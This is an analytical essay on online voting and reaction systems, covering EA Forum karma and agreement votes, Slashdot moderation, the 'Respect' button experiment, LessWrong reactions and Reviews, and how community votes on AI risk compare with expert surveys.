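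Young's thread is some evidence that audience size isn't the only factor. Everyone who opened it saw much the same list of suggestions, so differences in readership should have been smaller than across the whole Forum. Some differences would have remained, because readers see the top comments first and may not reach the bottom.

The Forum's team could next compare the two votes each person cast on a comment. For each comment, it could count how many of the people who agreed also upvoted it, and how many of those who disagreed did. In the example above, both comments have a gap of 30 percentage points between the two groups. Both groups are voting on the same comment, so the gap can't come from some comments being truer or more popular than others. The team could publish these counts without revealing how anybody voted. It would have to allow for people who cast only one vote, since they may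 differ from those who cast both. On one comment that a user examined in November 2022, 11 people had voted on karma and only 7 on agreement.

A large gap could mean that voters had fallen for a halo effect, spotted a real error or followed a deliberate policy. An experiment could better distinguish these explanations. Researchers could write two versions of a comment about a charity trial, with the same sample, method and reasoning but opposite results. Readers would first say which result they expected, then see one version at random. If they rated the method lower when the result was unwelcome, that would be good evidence of a halo effect, though a very surprising result gives some reason to look for problems. Asking readers afterwards why they voted that way would help identify those who downvote bad conclusions on principle.

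To test the link between truth and usefulness, an analyst could collect old comments whose main claims people can now check. The analyst could then see whether, among comments that turned out equally accurate, those with more agreement at the time also got more karma. If so, accuracy isn't the whole explanation. An analyst couldn't yet run this test on the Forum's arguments about the long-term effects of AI.

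The second vote can still be useful when the two scores are strongly correlated. Even a correlation of 0.8 would leave 36 per cent of the variation in one score unexplained by the other, and the designers wanted to protect the comments that people value but disagree with. The more worrying possibility is that disagreement has already lowered the karma of those comments, which a chart of the two totals couldn't show.

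### How vote weight blurs an agreement score

People had complained about the EA Forum's weighted votes even before the weights applied to agreement. In *Revisiting the karma system*, from May 2022, a user who had written fewer than a dozen posts said their strong vote was worth 5 points and would soon be worth 6. The user thought this was far too much compared with a beginner's, and worried that a small group could decide what everybody else saw.

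Because votes are weighted, the agreement score can hide which side has more people. If two users agree with strong votes worth 9 each and six disagree with normal votes worth 2 each, the score is +6, which looks like mild agreement even though three-quarters of the voters disagree.

As one user remarked under the 2022 analysis, people with long histories on the Forum may be more inclined to defend the movement, and their votes count for more. High agreement on a comment defending the movement's leaders might therefore reflect broad support, or a smaller group whose votes carry more weight.

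In *Poll*, an April 2025 discussion, the Forum's users marked on a scale how much they agreed that vote power should increase with karma, and debated the question at length. Toby Tremlett defended the system, saying that it helped keep moderation sustainable and that he usually agreed when he saw posts voted below zero. A critic replied that volunteers moderate Reddit's Excel forum, which is roughly three times as active. Another participant answered that the EA Forum also has to handle sudden crises like FTX.

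One objection concerned strong votes more than weights. Someone with modest karma who strong-votes on everything can have more influence than a senior user who rarely does. A commenter gave the example of a post with three strong downvotes worth 9, 8 and 7 and nine normal upvotes worth 2 each. Its score would be −6 even though three-quarters of the voters upvoted it. The commenter proposed counting at most a third of the votes on each side as strong when deciding what to hide. The three downvotes would then subtract 13 points instead of 24, and the post would have a score of +5.

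Others feared that the larger faction's votes would keep gaining weight. The scale slows this, since a strong vote gains only 4 points between 1,000 and 25,000 karma. But one user described losing voting power when opponents went back and downvoted old posts, and suspected that most people who disliked the system had left. If so, a poll of the remaining users would overstate the system's popularity.

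Another user proposed that agreement votes should always count as +1 or −1, with no strong votes. It makes sense to test this because agreement votes play no part in moderation. One commenter objected that the rest of the internet already works that way, but found the proposal more reasonable after realising that it covered only agreement. The Forum's team applied a similar rule when it used agreement votes to poll users about a planned change to the site. It asked for normal votes only and said it would cancel any strong ones.

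If everyone's votes counted equally, readers couldn't show that they were especially confident, though giving everyone a strong vote worth 2 would solve that. Fake accounts would also become more useful, because a new account's vote would count as much as anyone's. The Forum might therefore need to require a little karma before people could vote on agreement.

A percentage would be clearer still. One participant in the June 2022 discussion suggested adding five imaginary votes to each side so that a few voters couldn't produce an extreme figure. Four agree votes with none against would then show as 64 per cent, and forty as 90 per cent. The line used in the 2025 poll gives even more detail by showing each participant's position, but few people would want to fill one in for every comment.

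### Topics that many readers can judge

Even if everyone voted on quality separately from agreement, and all votes had equal weight, karma would still favour some subjects. Lizka and Ben think this is because the Forum's readers have different specialities, such as animal welfare, global health or forecasting, but share an interest in the movement itself. More people therefore feel able to vote on posts about the community, and since most votes are upvotes, posts with more voters usually get more karma. The ten highest-karma posts of 2022 were all about the community, although community posts received less than a third of that year's karma.

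Suppose 600 people vote on a post about the movement's culture and 70 per cent of them upvote it, while 60 people vote on a technical post about vaccine trials and 95 per cent upvote it. If each vote is worth one point, the culture post scores +240 and the technical post +54. An agreement vote wouldn't change either score. It lets voters record agreement separately from quality, but it doesn't add votes from people who didn't feel qualified to judge the post.

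Lizka and Ben worried that karma could mislead writers about what the community values. For example, someone might post about a problem with randomised trials and get a few questions and a little appreciation, then write a quick complaint about the Forum's font and get far more karma. If this happens often enough, the writer may conclude that the community cares more about fonts. Newcomers who look at the top posts to see what the Forum is about may get the same impression.

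In *j s shortform*, a LessWrong user defends weighted votes by arguing that "one person one vote" would reward whatever is most accessible and popular. That may be right, but the EA Forum already weighted its votes in 2022, and community posts still took the top ten places, perhaps because experienced users also have opinions about the community.

Users suggested several corrections. The Forum could shrink votes on community posts, so that a normal vote worth 2 and a strong vote worth 6 counted as 1.33 and 4. It could rank posts within each subject and then combine the rankings. It could also consider the share of votes that are upvotes. This would help good technical posts with small audiences, but its proposer noted that it would also push controversial posts down. If some of the downvotes come from disagreement, using the share would increase the effect of disagreement on the rankings.

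One reader liked karma as it was, because a high score reliably meant that a post was interesting and accessible to a non-specialist. This reader thought karma misses many good posts but seldom promotes bad ones. Another asked what entitled the Forum's staff to decide which posts were more important. Lizka answered a similar challenge by saying that the bias appears even among posts on the same broad subject. For example, people might agree that better fact-checking matters more to the Forum than its font but still spend more time discussing the font, because everyone can join in.

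The Forum's one other measure to compare with karma comes from a review of 2022, in which users could mark that year's posts as "most valuable". *Posts from 2022 you thought were valuable (or underrated)* (Lizka, 2023) lists the posts with the most marks and those with many marks relative to their karma. Relatively few people took part, and Lizka suspected that they hadn't marked posts very carefully. The site also showed them the posts in order of karma, so the marks weren't independent of it. A random order would have made the test fairer.

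## Named buttons: Slashdot, the Respect experiment and forum reactions

Even with two scores, an author can't tell what to fix. One newcomer to the EA Forum had received negative karma a few times without any explanation, and knew only that somebody had read the piece and disliked something about it. Clicking a button labelled with a reason, such as "unclear" or "off topic", takes the reader hardly more effort than clicking an arrow and gives the author more information. Named buttons may not keep agreement out of the judgement, however, because a reader who dislikes a conclusion can pick an unflattering label as easily as the down arrow.

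### Slashdot: many labels, one score

Slashdot, a news site about technology and open-source software, gave its moderators named buttons about twenty years before LessWrong tried them. Lampe and Resnick's *Slash(dot) and Burn* (2004) analysed two months of Slashdot's logs from mid-2003, when the site had about a third of a million visitors a day and the median story drew 257 comments.

Every comment on Slashdot had a score between −1 and +5. Comments usually started at +1, but anonymous comments started at 0, and those by users with especially high karma could start at +2. Most moderators were ordinary users with high karma. The site gave them five points at a time, which they had to use within three days. To use a point, a moderator chose a label from a list that included "Insightful", "Funny", "Offtopic", "Troll" and "Overrated". Each label moved the score up or down by one. Readers who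 kept the default settings saw top-level comments at +1 or above, but replies only at +4 or above.

The score therefore lost the reasons that moderators had given by choosing labels. A joke with four "Funny" labels rose from +1 to +5, as did a careful explanation with four "Insightful" labels. Two "Insightful" and two "Troll" labels cancelled out, as opposing karma votes do. "Overrated" meant only that a comment's current score was too high, and a moderator who simply disagreed with the comment could use it without accusing the author of anything.

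In other ways the score was better than karma. Every moderator's point counted equally, and the ceiling of +5 kept a comment with broad appeal from finishing hundreds of points above a specialist one.

Slashdot also asked users to check one another's moderation. These "meta-moderators" saw a comment and the label it had received, then marked the decision fair or unfair. They made almost 1.6 million such judgements in the two months and agreed with the moderator in 92 per cent of them. The figure was 94 per cent for labels that raised a score and 77 per cent for labels that lowered one. Some moderators may have used "Troll" or "Overrated" against opinions they disliked, which could explain the gap, but people may also find it harder to agree on what is bad than on what is good.

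High agreement among users doesn't show that the labels were accurate. If most of Slashdot's readers preferred open-source software, a moderator who marked a defence of Microsoft as "Troll" could expect most meta-moderators to call that fair. Lampe and Resnick suggested asking a random sample of users what score each comment should have. That would be a better check on individual moderators, but researchers would have to compare the answers of people on different sides to catch a bias that most users share.

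Moderators were also slow. On a typical story, half of the comments had arrived within 174 minutes, and more than 40 per cent of the comments that reached +4 took longer than that to get there. Moderators rated 59 per cent of the earliest fifth of comments on a story and 7 per cent of the last fifth. The difference remained when Lampe and Resnick controlled for comment length, the commenter's karma and whether the commenter was anonymous, although late comments may have been worse in other ways.

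Moderators' mistakes often went uncorrected. When at least two-thirds of meta-moderators thought that a moderator had wrongly lowered a score, somebody later raised it again only 40 per cent of the time. The chance was 57 per cent for a comment at +4 and 25 per cent for one at −1, probably because moderators could hide low-scoring comments, as other readers did. So a good comment that a moderator had unfairly called a troll was least likely to have its score raised again when that score was already low, and the label didn't bring it to anyone's attention.

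### "Like", "Recommend" or "Respect"

A site can also keep a single button and change the word on it. Stroud (2013), in *Engaging News Project Results*, argued that "like" may make partisan reactions worse because it prompts people to think in terms of agreeing or disagreeing. A 2012 survey had already suggested that clicks on news sites mixed several judgements, as 123 people who had clicked "like" or "recommend" gave reasons that included sharing information, marking a good article and expressing agreement.

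Stroud and two colleagues then tested the word "respect". The fullest account of the experiment comes from the Center for Media Engagement, a research group at the University of Texas at Austin. The researchers recruited 780 American adults who roughly matched the country's internet users, and asked for their opinions on either gay rights or right-to-work laws, which let employees keep a job without paying union dues. Each participant then read a news story about either a new right-to-work law in Michigan or a Republican lesbian.

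Each story had eight comments below it, four left-leaning and four right-leaning. Everyone who read the same story saw the same comments, but a third of the participants saw "Like" buttons beside them, a third "Recommend" and a third "Respect". About 130 people saw each combination of story and button. A number beside each button showed how many people had supposedly clicked it. This number was the same for all three labels, so herding can't explain a difference between them.

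Participants clicked more often on comments they agreed with, and the button's label sometimes changed the size of that gap. The label made no difference on comments opposing right-to-work laws, but "Respect" drew more clicks on comments favouring gay rights, whatever participants thought of the issue. Participants clicked an average of 1.02 times when the button was labelled "Like", 1.13 times when it was labelled "Recommend" and 1.69 times when it was labelled "Respect".

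That rise is good for a newspaper that wants active readers, but it doesn't show people giving credit to the other side in particular. Clicks on the right-leaning comments are better evidence of that. The table gives the regression coefficients from the Center's notes, which measure how strongly readers' own opinions predicted their clicks on those comments. A coefficient of zero would mean that opinion made no difference.

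| Comments | "Like" | "Recommend" | "Respect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring right-to-work laws | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Opposing gay rights | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

The values in the second row are negative because the researchers measured support for gay rights, and supporters clicked less on comments opposing those rights. The rows use different opinion scales, so values can be compared only within a row. In both rows, opinion affected clicks least when the button said "Respect". People who disagreed with a right-leaning comment were more willing to click "Respect" than "Like".

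The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The difference between "Like" and "Respect" was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level for the story on right-to-work laws but not for the one on gay rights, where only the difference between "Recommend" and "Respect" was significant. The experiment tested three labels across two stories and two kinds of comment, which allowed many comparisons in which a difference could appear by chance. The label also made no difference to how long people spent with the comments, which averaged 130 seconds.

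A larger limitation is that the experiment measured whose comments people clicked on but didn't compare well-argued comments with badly argued ones, so it can't show whether the clicks reflected quality. A reader who clicks "respect" on a sloppy opposing comment hasn't separated quality from agreement any better than a reader who likes only her own side. Unlike the experiment with "trust" buttons, this one had no right answers to compare the clicks with. A better test of "respect" would include a strong and a weak comment on each side of an issue. The button would succeed if readers clicked mainly on the stronger of the two comments they disagreed with.

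Publicity for the "Respect" button made stronger claims than the published paper. In *Like, Recommend, or Respect?*, Stroud, Muddiman and Scacco (2017) report less partisan clicking only "in some instances", and a pattern for "Recommend" that differed between the two issues. The change they describe came partly from people clicking less on their own side's comments and partly from people clicking more on the other side's. Four years earlier, the university had announced the findings under the headline *‘Respect’ Button is Better for Democracy Than ‘Like’ Button, Study Finds*, claiming that "some participants" were "up to 50 percent more willing" to click on opposing comments. Big Think's *The Case For Adding A “Respect” Option* then dropped "some participants" and gave the figure for everyone who saw the button.

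"Up to 50 per cent" describes the most favourable case, and the Center also reports a case with no effect. The published averages include one rise of 50 per cent, from 1.13 clicks with "Recommend" to 1.69 with "Respect". That rise was for comments favouring gay rights and includes readers who agreed with them, so it doesn't measure how much more often people click "Respect" than "Recommend" on opinions they reject.

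At least one site adopted the idea. TribTalk's *A little respect* (2014) explained that the site, which published opinion columns, had put a "respect" icon on its comments because readers may think an opinion is well written or well argued even if they don't like it. The change requires nothing extra from readers and adds nothing to the page, but it gives readers no way to record that they disagree.

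### LessWrong's reactions

In May 2023, LessWrong introduced many labels, called reactions, that readers can add to comments. These reactions don't add to a score as Slashdot's labels do. They are also public, unlike votes, so anyone can hover over an icon to see who clicked it.

The developer who introduced reactions on LessWrong thought the site made authors feel less appreciated than they were. Readers who like a comment mostly upvote it without replying, while those who dislike it are more likely to reply, so most of the written feedback authors get is critical. The developer also found a list of respected names more motivating than a high karma score, and minded negative reactions less from people they didn't respect.

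Seeing a name can also help readers judge whether the person disagreeing knows the subject, which they can't learn from an agreement score. But people may hold back when their names are public. EA Forum users debating a similar plan there worried that an honest opinion could hurt someone professionally, and one thought the apparent support for a comment would become less accurate if nobody could agree or disagree anonymously. LessWrong's agreement votes still let people do so anonymously.

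Readers can also vote against a reaction. The reason was that a label such as "strawman", unlike a heart, makes a claim about the comment that can be wrong. Votes against a label also show the voter's name, and once they equal the votes for it, the icon disappears unless a reader hovers over the reactions. One user objected that a vote against "concrete" means only that the label should go, not that the comment was vague, and wanted each reaction to have an opposite label instead. That seems right, because if three people call an argument weak and three others vote against the label, readers who don't hover won't see that six people publicly judged the argument.

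A few weeks of testing produced a more useful feature, which lets readers attach a reaction to a single passage. The reader selects some words in a comment and picks a label, and the site highlights those words for anyone who hovers over the icon. This largely solves the problem of having one agreement vote for a comment with five claims, since a reader can accept four and mark the fifth. It also answers a complaint from LessWrong's first discussion of reactions, that an "unclear" on a whole comment would be maddening because the author couldn't tell which point was unclear.

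The palette has since grown to more than 60 reactions. They include "strong argument", "weak argument", "changed my mind", "difficult to parse", "examples?" and "that's a crux", which means the reader's other beliefs depend on the point. Nine are probabilities, from less than 1 per cent to at least 99 per cent. Someone who posts a forecast about future AI systems learns much more from a signed "10% likely" than from a disagreement vote.

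Adding labels doesn't guarantee that people will use them as described. An early reaction, "I checked, it's false", was meant for readers who had looked up sources or tested the claim. One user who had watched it in use estimated that at least a third of the people clicking it just meant that they disagreed. This is a rough guess, but it suggests that any label that lends authority to an opinion could be misused in the same way. The later palette includes neither that reaction nor its counterpart for true claims.

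Another participant proposed that reactions should only report how a comment struck the reader, which would have excluded such labels. They argued that nobody can dispute that somebody else found a paragraph hard to follow, but that a claim about the comment, such as "wrong", belongs in a reply, where the author can answer it. LessWrong didn't adopt the rule, and "weak argument" breaks it, but it is a good guide to which reactions are most likely to help. "Difficult to parse" and "examples?" give the author something to do, and are fairly easy to click on a comment whose conclusion one accepts. "Weak argument" is closer to the judgement of quality that named reactions are meant to isolate, so it is also more open to the halo effect.

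### The EA Forum's smaller set

The EA Forum followed with what its staff called "a trimmed down set of reactions", again on comments only. The staff wanted to make positive feedback easier to give. They merged the new buttons with agreement voting, so "agree" and "disagree" appear among the other reactions instead of on a separate scale. Those two remain anonymous, while the others show who reacted.

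In the same change, the staff removed strong agreement and disagreement under new posts, which met part of the complaint about weighted agreement scores. Karma votes kept their strong version, so a reader who feels strongly about a claim can express that only in words or with the vote that affects ranking. There appear to be no public figures on whether strong karma votes became more closely tied to agreement afterwards.

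Several users cared more about having agreement votes on posts. One thought too many people downvoted posts they disagreed with, and proposed a plain "disagree" reaction as an alternative. The staff hesitated because a post makes many points at once. Another user replied that many posts give a few arguments for one conclusion, so disagreeing with the post can reasonably mean rejecting that conclusion. The staff said they were keen to try reactions on posts later.

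### Clutter and curt replies

Some LessWrong readers felt overwhelmed by reaction icons as a third kind of feedback on the same comment. One felt this way even while admitting that the icons shouldn't be hard to ignore. Others couldn't tell whether "missed the point" referred to the comment or the reader. "I saw this" could mean that the reader had seen the comment or had seen the same idea elsewhere.

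CaringBridge, a non-profit site where patients and their families post news about an illness, had similar trouble with only four reactions. Visitors could click a heart or write a comment until January 2021, when the site added praying hands, a happy face and a sad face. For *"Thoughts & Prayers"*, Smith, Hillberg and Levonian (2023) collected 808 survey responses shortly after the change and interviewed 13 of the respondents. Nearly everyone could use the heart without fear of giving offence. With four buttons, visitors had to decide whether a sad face would show sympathy or make a sick person feel worse, and recipients had to guess what it meant. Still, 47 per cent of respondents wanted more reactions, and only 8 per cent wanted fewer.

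Labels that end a conversation drew the sharpest objections on LessWrong. One user thought "not planning to respond" and "I already addressed this" were rude, and compared them to texting "ok" in reply to a long, detailed message. Another defended them, because sometimes two people are too far apart to explain themselves in a reasonable time, and saying so is kinder than disappearing. The later palette includes both "already addressed" and "bowing out". "Already addressed" would be less dismissive if it linked to the answer, as someone suggested at the time. Without a link, the person who receives the label has to search the thread for an answer that may not exist.

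### Do reactions replace written replies?

The worry that people would click instead of writing returned when LessWrong added reactions. One user valued the site for its complete sentences and thought reactions could make it much worse if they replaced comments. A click does little harm if the reader would otherwise have written only "I agree", and it helps the author if the reader would otherwise have said nothing. It does more harm if the reader would otherwise have written a paragraph explaining what is wrong with an argument.

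The CaringBridge study has some evidence on whether reactions replace silence. About half of the visitors surveyed often or always didn't know what to write in a comment, and 54 per cent said that they often or always used a reaction when this happened. Among the people who posted updates, 78 per cent would rather receive a heart than nothing. About 48 per cent valued comments more than reactions and 49 per cent valued them equally, while only 14 of the 437 valued reactions more. Some feared that the new buttons would reduce the number of comments. Smith and colleagues didn't test whether this had happened, because they studied people's opinions and left records of their behaviour for later work. Even a clear answer wouldn't settle the question for a research forum, because a sick person's update rarely needs a rebuttal.

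GitHub, where programmers share code, introduced reactions in 2016 partly to get rid of long threads made up mostly of emoji. Borges (2019), in *Beyond Textual Issues*, examined more than 2.5 million issues, which are reports of faults or requests for changes, and 9.7 million comments on them. Emoji-only comments became less common after the launch, a harmless case of reactions replacing comments. Issues with reactions also had longer discussions, and negative reactions didn't seem to discourage people from taking part. This doesn't show that reactions encourage writing, since an important or disputed request will attract plenty of both, but it does make it unlikely that a few reactions usually end a discussion.

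GitHub's figures on the use of specific labels are less encouraging. Users could choose among six reactions, but 78.7 per cent of all clicks were on the thumbs up. "Confused", perhaps the most useful to an author, got 1.7 per cent. When a general sign of approval is available, most people seem to choose it, which gives a site little more information than an upvote would. LessWrong's palette also includes a thumbs up, defined as a vague good feeling about the comment.

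Son, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *More Than React*, looked more closely at 20 reactions to comments on proposed changes to code. In eight cases, the person who reacted also went on to write about the same topic. In the other twelve, they wrote nothing more, but nobody knows whether they would have written something without the button. The sample is tiny, and the researchers meant this analysis only as preparation for a larger study.

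Reactions might also affect the people who receive them. UT Austin News' *lets use the online comment section of newspapers more* (2016) described an analysis of 9 million comments on the New York Times website. In the 30 days after getting at least one "recommend" on a comment, people posted 2.1 more comments on average. Frequent commenters may be better at writing comments that others recommend, so the button may have caused little of this difference. If it did cause some, a site could lose a few replies from people who click instead of replying and gain others from people who feel noticed.

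LessWrong was well placed to test how reactions affect what people write. One user had suggested turning reactions on for a random half of new posts and comparing how much people wrote, and the team briefly turned them on by default for half of the posts. It then extended them to all new posts, partly to get data faster and partly because it thought the site had too few posts and comments for an interesting comparison. Waiting several months would have provided more of both, with little downside. Counting the replies that gave a reason for disagreeing would have been a better measure than the amount of text, which also falls when people stop writing "me too".

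## AI safety posts: whether karma matches later and expert judgement

A post usually gets most of its votes soon after publication, when readers can tell whether it is exciting but not whether its ideas will hold up. Two ways to check this first reaction are to ask readers again a year or two later and to ask other people, such as researchers who work on the subject. Neither check gives a post's true value, but if karma measures quality, it should at least roughly agree with both.

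### Voting again after the excitement

Since 2019, LessWrong has held an annual Review in which users look back at posts from an earlier year. LessWrong compares it to peer review. Users first spend two weeks nominating posts, and any post with two positive votes advances to the next stage. They then have a month to write reviews. A post needs at least one review to reach the final vote, which lasts two weeks.

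Voters in the Review judge how important each post was as an intellectual contribution. According to *Are we full of bullshit?*, which launched the Review of 2024's posts, each voter has 500 points. A vote of strength 1 uses 1 point, strength 4 uses 10 and strength 9 uses 45, so a voter can cast at most eleven votes of strength 9. An ordinary strong upvote uses no points, which makes the Review vote a more careful statement of what somebody values.

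Criticism from the Review also stays visible, because the site shows any critical review with at least 10 karma wherever it features the post. In the Review of 2023's posts, voters ranked a paper on AI control first. AI control means keeping AI systems safe even if they try to subvert the safeguards. Readers who skim the list of winners also see John Wentworth's argument against that kind of research.

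A post needs at least one review to reach the final vote, so even a critical review helps it get there. One user suggested letting critics mark their reviews as critical so that these wouldn't count towards the requirement.

The Review has a similar problem to karma. The team originally planned to have voters say separately which posts seemed useful and which seemed "epistemically sound", but the first Review used a single vote. In *Bounty offered for Analysis of the Results*, a discussion of the outcome, one organiser worried that people had ranked posts by prestige more than by truth or usefulness.

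### The posts of 2018

Only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote in the first Review. Pace reported in *2018 Review* that 59 of the 430 eligible users voted, on 75 posts. A reader then compared the vote totals with the posts' karma and found a correlation of 0.355, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in karma therefore accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation in the later vote. With so few posts, the estimate is imprecise, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.54.

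Leaving out one post, "Affordance Widths", which scored −140 in the Review, raises the correlation to 0.425. The organiser who worried about prestige thought the post's argument was basically true but not good enough for the team's planned book of winning posts, and blamed the score on voters who didn't want its author in the book. The site had deliberately hidden authors' names in that Review, as Raemon (2024) recalled in *The 2023 LessWrong Review*, but this evidently does little when a forum's regular readers already know who wrote what.

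A commenter who plotted the data saw a decent relationship up to about 150 karma and very little above that. Another thought the relationship held across the whole range, apart from three huge outliers at the top. If the first reading is right, readers can use karma to distinguish good posts from mediocre ones, but not to distinguish very good posts from those that are merely popular.

Herding or a change in the software could produce this pattern. Until June 2018, every vote counted at the voter's full strength, so karma from the first half of that year isn't quite on the same scale as karma from the second half.

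The correlation of 0.355 is also biased in two opposite directions. People mostly voted in the Review for posts they had read, and more people read posts with high karma, which makes karma look like a better predictor than it is. But users had also narrowed about 1,500 LessWrong posts from 2018 to 75 before the final vote, and looking only at those 75 understates how well karma predicts the vote across the full set. If karma varied twice as much across all 1,500 posts, and its relationship with the later vote was otherwise the same, the correlation would be about 0.6.

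The figure is better evidence of which well-liked posts people still value later than of whether karma separates good posts from bad ones. The later judges also weren't independent of the earlier ones, because they were established users, many of whom had presumably voted on the same posts when they first appeared.

### Later Reviews

After 88 people had voted in the Review of 2019 posts, Oliver Habryka reported "little correlation" between the results and karma. He called this an important sanity check, because a Review that only reproduced the karma ranking would be a waste of effort. He trusted the Review's results much more than a list sorted by karma. There appear to be no published correlations for later years, but anyone could calculate them from the spreadsheets of results that the team has released.

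The Review can add information only if its votes have a low correlation with karma, but a low correlation doesn't show that it does, since random votes wouldn't correlate with karma at all. A better check would be to split the voters into two halves and compare their rankings. If the two rankings are similar and karma still doesn't match them, the Review is measuring something real that karma misses.

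The figure for 2024 is rougher. Whenever a LessWrong post reaches 100 karma, a bot opens a prediction market, where people bet on whether the post will be among the roughly 50 that the Review selects. *The LessWrong team was selling dollars for 86 cents* counts 364 posts from 2024 with at least 100 karma, so at most about 14 per cent of them could be selected.

The same essay gives examples of popular posts that seemed almost certain to fail, including a fundraising appeal, an April Fools' joke, the results of a community survey and a link to an obituary of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. People who upvoted the obituary were mostly expressing sadness or respect, so their votes don't show that they judge research badly. A low success rate therefore partly reflects posts that people upvote for reasons unrelated to quality or agreement.

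The weighting of Review votes has also changed over the years. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, the organisers multiplied each ballot by the strength of the voter's ordinary strong vote, so people with a lot of influence over the original karma also had a lot of influence over the Review results. This makes the Review a weaker test of those people's judgement.

### Two comparisons on the EA Forum

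The EA Forum held a similar exercise covering everything published before 2021. *Effective Altruism The First Decade Forum Review* invited anyone who had opened an account before December 2021 to score posts from −9 to +9.

Nathan Young compared the Review's results with karma in *Karma Police*. He took the top 150 posts in the Review and the top 371 by karma, adjusted because the Forum used to have fewer voters, and found a correlation of 0.47 between the two rankings. More than half of the 150 weren't among the 371. Young gave each of these a karma rank of 1,000, whether it had just missed the list or hardly anybody had noticed it, and the correlation depends heavily on that choice. The number of missing posts is more informative, because someone who read the whole karma list would still have missed most of the posts that users later considered most valuable.

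Grilo (2022), in *What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma?*, compared karma with the researcher Nuño Sempere's estimates of posts' impact. Sempere had estimated a range for each of ten posts that won the Forum's prize, using a unit called the quality-adjusted research paper. Grilo ran a regression on eight of these posts, using the middle of each range. The correlation between karma and estimated impact was 0.43, with a p-value of 0.28, meaning that a correlation at least this strong would appear about 28% of the time if the two were unrelated.

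Eight posts, or even ten, can show very little. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this correlation runs from about −0.39 to 0.87, so the data are consistent with a strong positive relationship, no relationship, or a moderate negative one. Grilo would have needed about 40 posts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.43. All the posts had also won a prize, so the sample excluded the bad posts that karma might have identified most easily. The impact figures were one person's estimates.

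The fitted equations confirm that the data can support few conclusions. The best one predicts about 67 karma for a thoughtful comment and only a third of a point more for a good blog post with ten times the impact. Grilo called such predictions "quite poor".

Commenters noted that any correlation between karma and impact depends on whose priorities define impact, which more data wouldn't change. One gave the example of invertebrate suffering, which only a small minority of the Forum's users consider a top priority. Users in that minority will find that the posts they value most have below-average karma. Grilo accepted that posts on less popular causes get less karma but thought this was mostly good, because attention should go to more pressing causes. This argument assumes that the majority has correctly identified which causes are more pressing.

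### A separate score from researchers

The AI Alignment Forum makes it possible to compare how different people judge the same post. Every post and comment there also appears on LessWrong, but the two sites keep separate karma. The Alignment Forum shows only the karma from its own members, who are researchers, while LessWrong shows both scores, with the Alignment Forum score in smaller type. Members can also promote a LessWrong post to the Alignment Forum, where it can then earn their karma.

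According to its 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!*, the AI Alignment Forum had between 50 and 100 members. Working professionally on AI alignment wasn't enough to qualify, and the forum was likely to offer someone membership only after their work had excited several existing members.

Raemon's announcement of the 2023 Review had 27 points on the Alignment Forum and 78 on LessWrong. Fewer people can vote on the Alignment Forum, so the lower score doesn't mean that researchers liked the post less.

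The Reviews give better evidence of where the groups differ, because organisers have also counted researchers' votes separately. For posts from 2018, the separate count moved a technical post, "Are Minimal Circuits Daemon Free?", into the overall top ten. For 2020, *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* reports that microCOVID, a tool for estimating the risk of catching Covid from everyday activities, won by a landslide among all voters. But Alignment Forum members gave a large lead to a draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, which also came first among users with at least 1,000 karma.

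This difference seems to reflect interests more than standards. Nearly everybody could use a Covid calculator in 2020, while the report mattered most to people planning research around its forecasts. The organiser found that established users and the full electorate chose almost the same top ten, apart from first place.

A researchers' score helps most with a technical argument that other readers can't check. But a group that admits people whose work its members already like may end up with similar opinions. One critic went through the membership list and thought it represented a particular viewpoint much better than it represented the field of AI alignment. Another thought the threshold for joining was so high that LessWrong had become the real alignment forum. Lowering it would bring in more views but also more people who can't follow the arguments, and a third score wouldn't remove that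 trade-off.

### Whose agreement?

Specialists disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. The usual benchmark is a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Kauk (2026) still used in November 2026 in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The survey asked for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent from 1,321 researchers. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

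People who choose to work on the problem give higher estimates. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in 2026. Their median estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, and their mean was 34 per cent. A commenter noted that the sceptical academics who call themselves AI ethicists were unlikely to attend it. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave an average estimate of 50.5 per cent before anyone had spoken.

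Other ways of selecting forecasters don't produce a consensus either. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included domain experts and people with strong forecasting records, the middle 90 per cent of estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37 per cent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from prominent individuals that range from below 0.01 per cent for Yann LeCun to 99.9 per cent for Roman Yampolskiy.

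Suppose somebody comments that the risk is at least 20 per cent. If everyone voted honestly and with equal weight, at least half of the summit's attendees would agree, because half gave 25 per cent or more, and at least half of the researchers in the 2023 survey would disagree, because half gave 5 per cent or less. The comment could therefore get a positive agreement score from one group of specialists and a negative one from the other. Some researchers may have changed their minds since 2023. The different deadlines can't explain the gap, because the researchers' question had no deadline, which should if anything have produced higher numbers.

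Groups come closer on narrower questions. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) in May and June 2026 how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave 62 per cent and the median superforecaster gave 70. Policy questions can divide people differently. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. A researcher who thinks extinction unlikely could still favour a slowdown for other reasons, so votes on one claim are a poor substitute for votes on the other.

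An agreement score on AI risk therefore mainly describes the people who voted. Writers can use it to learn what LessWrong's users believe, but a newcomer who takes +60 as the view of the whole field is mistaken.

### How many opinions are in a hundred votes

Even as a sample of one community, a hundred votes may contain much less information than a hundred independent votes would. If each vote equals the truth plus an independent error, averaging n votes divides the variance of the error by n. But voters who have read the same essays and talked to the same friends will tend to make the same mistakes, which averaging can't remove.

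Let r be the average correlation between two voters' errors. The variance of the average is then (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance of a single vote. The number of independent voters who would give an equally precise answer, called the effective number, is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

For 100 voters with r = 0.2, this is 100/20.8, or about 5.

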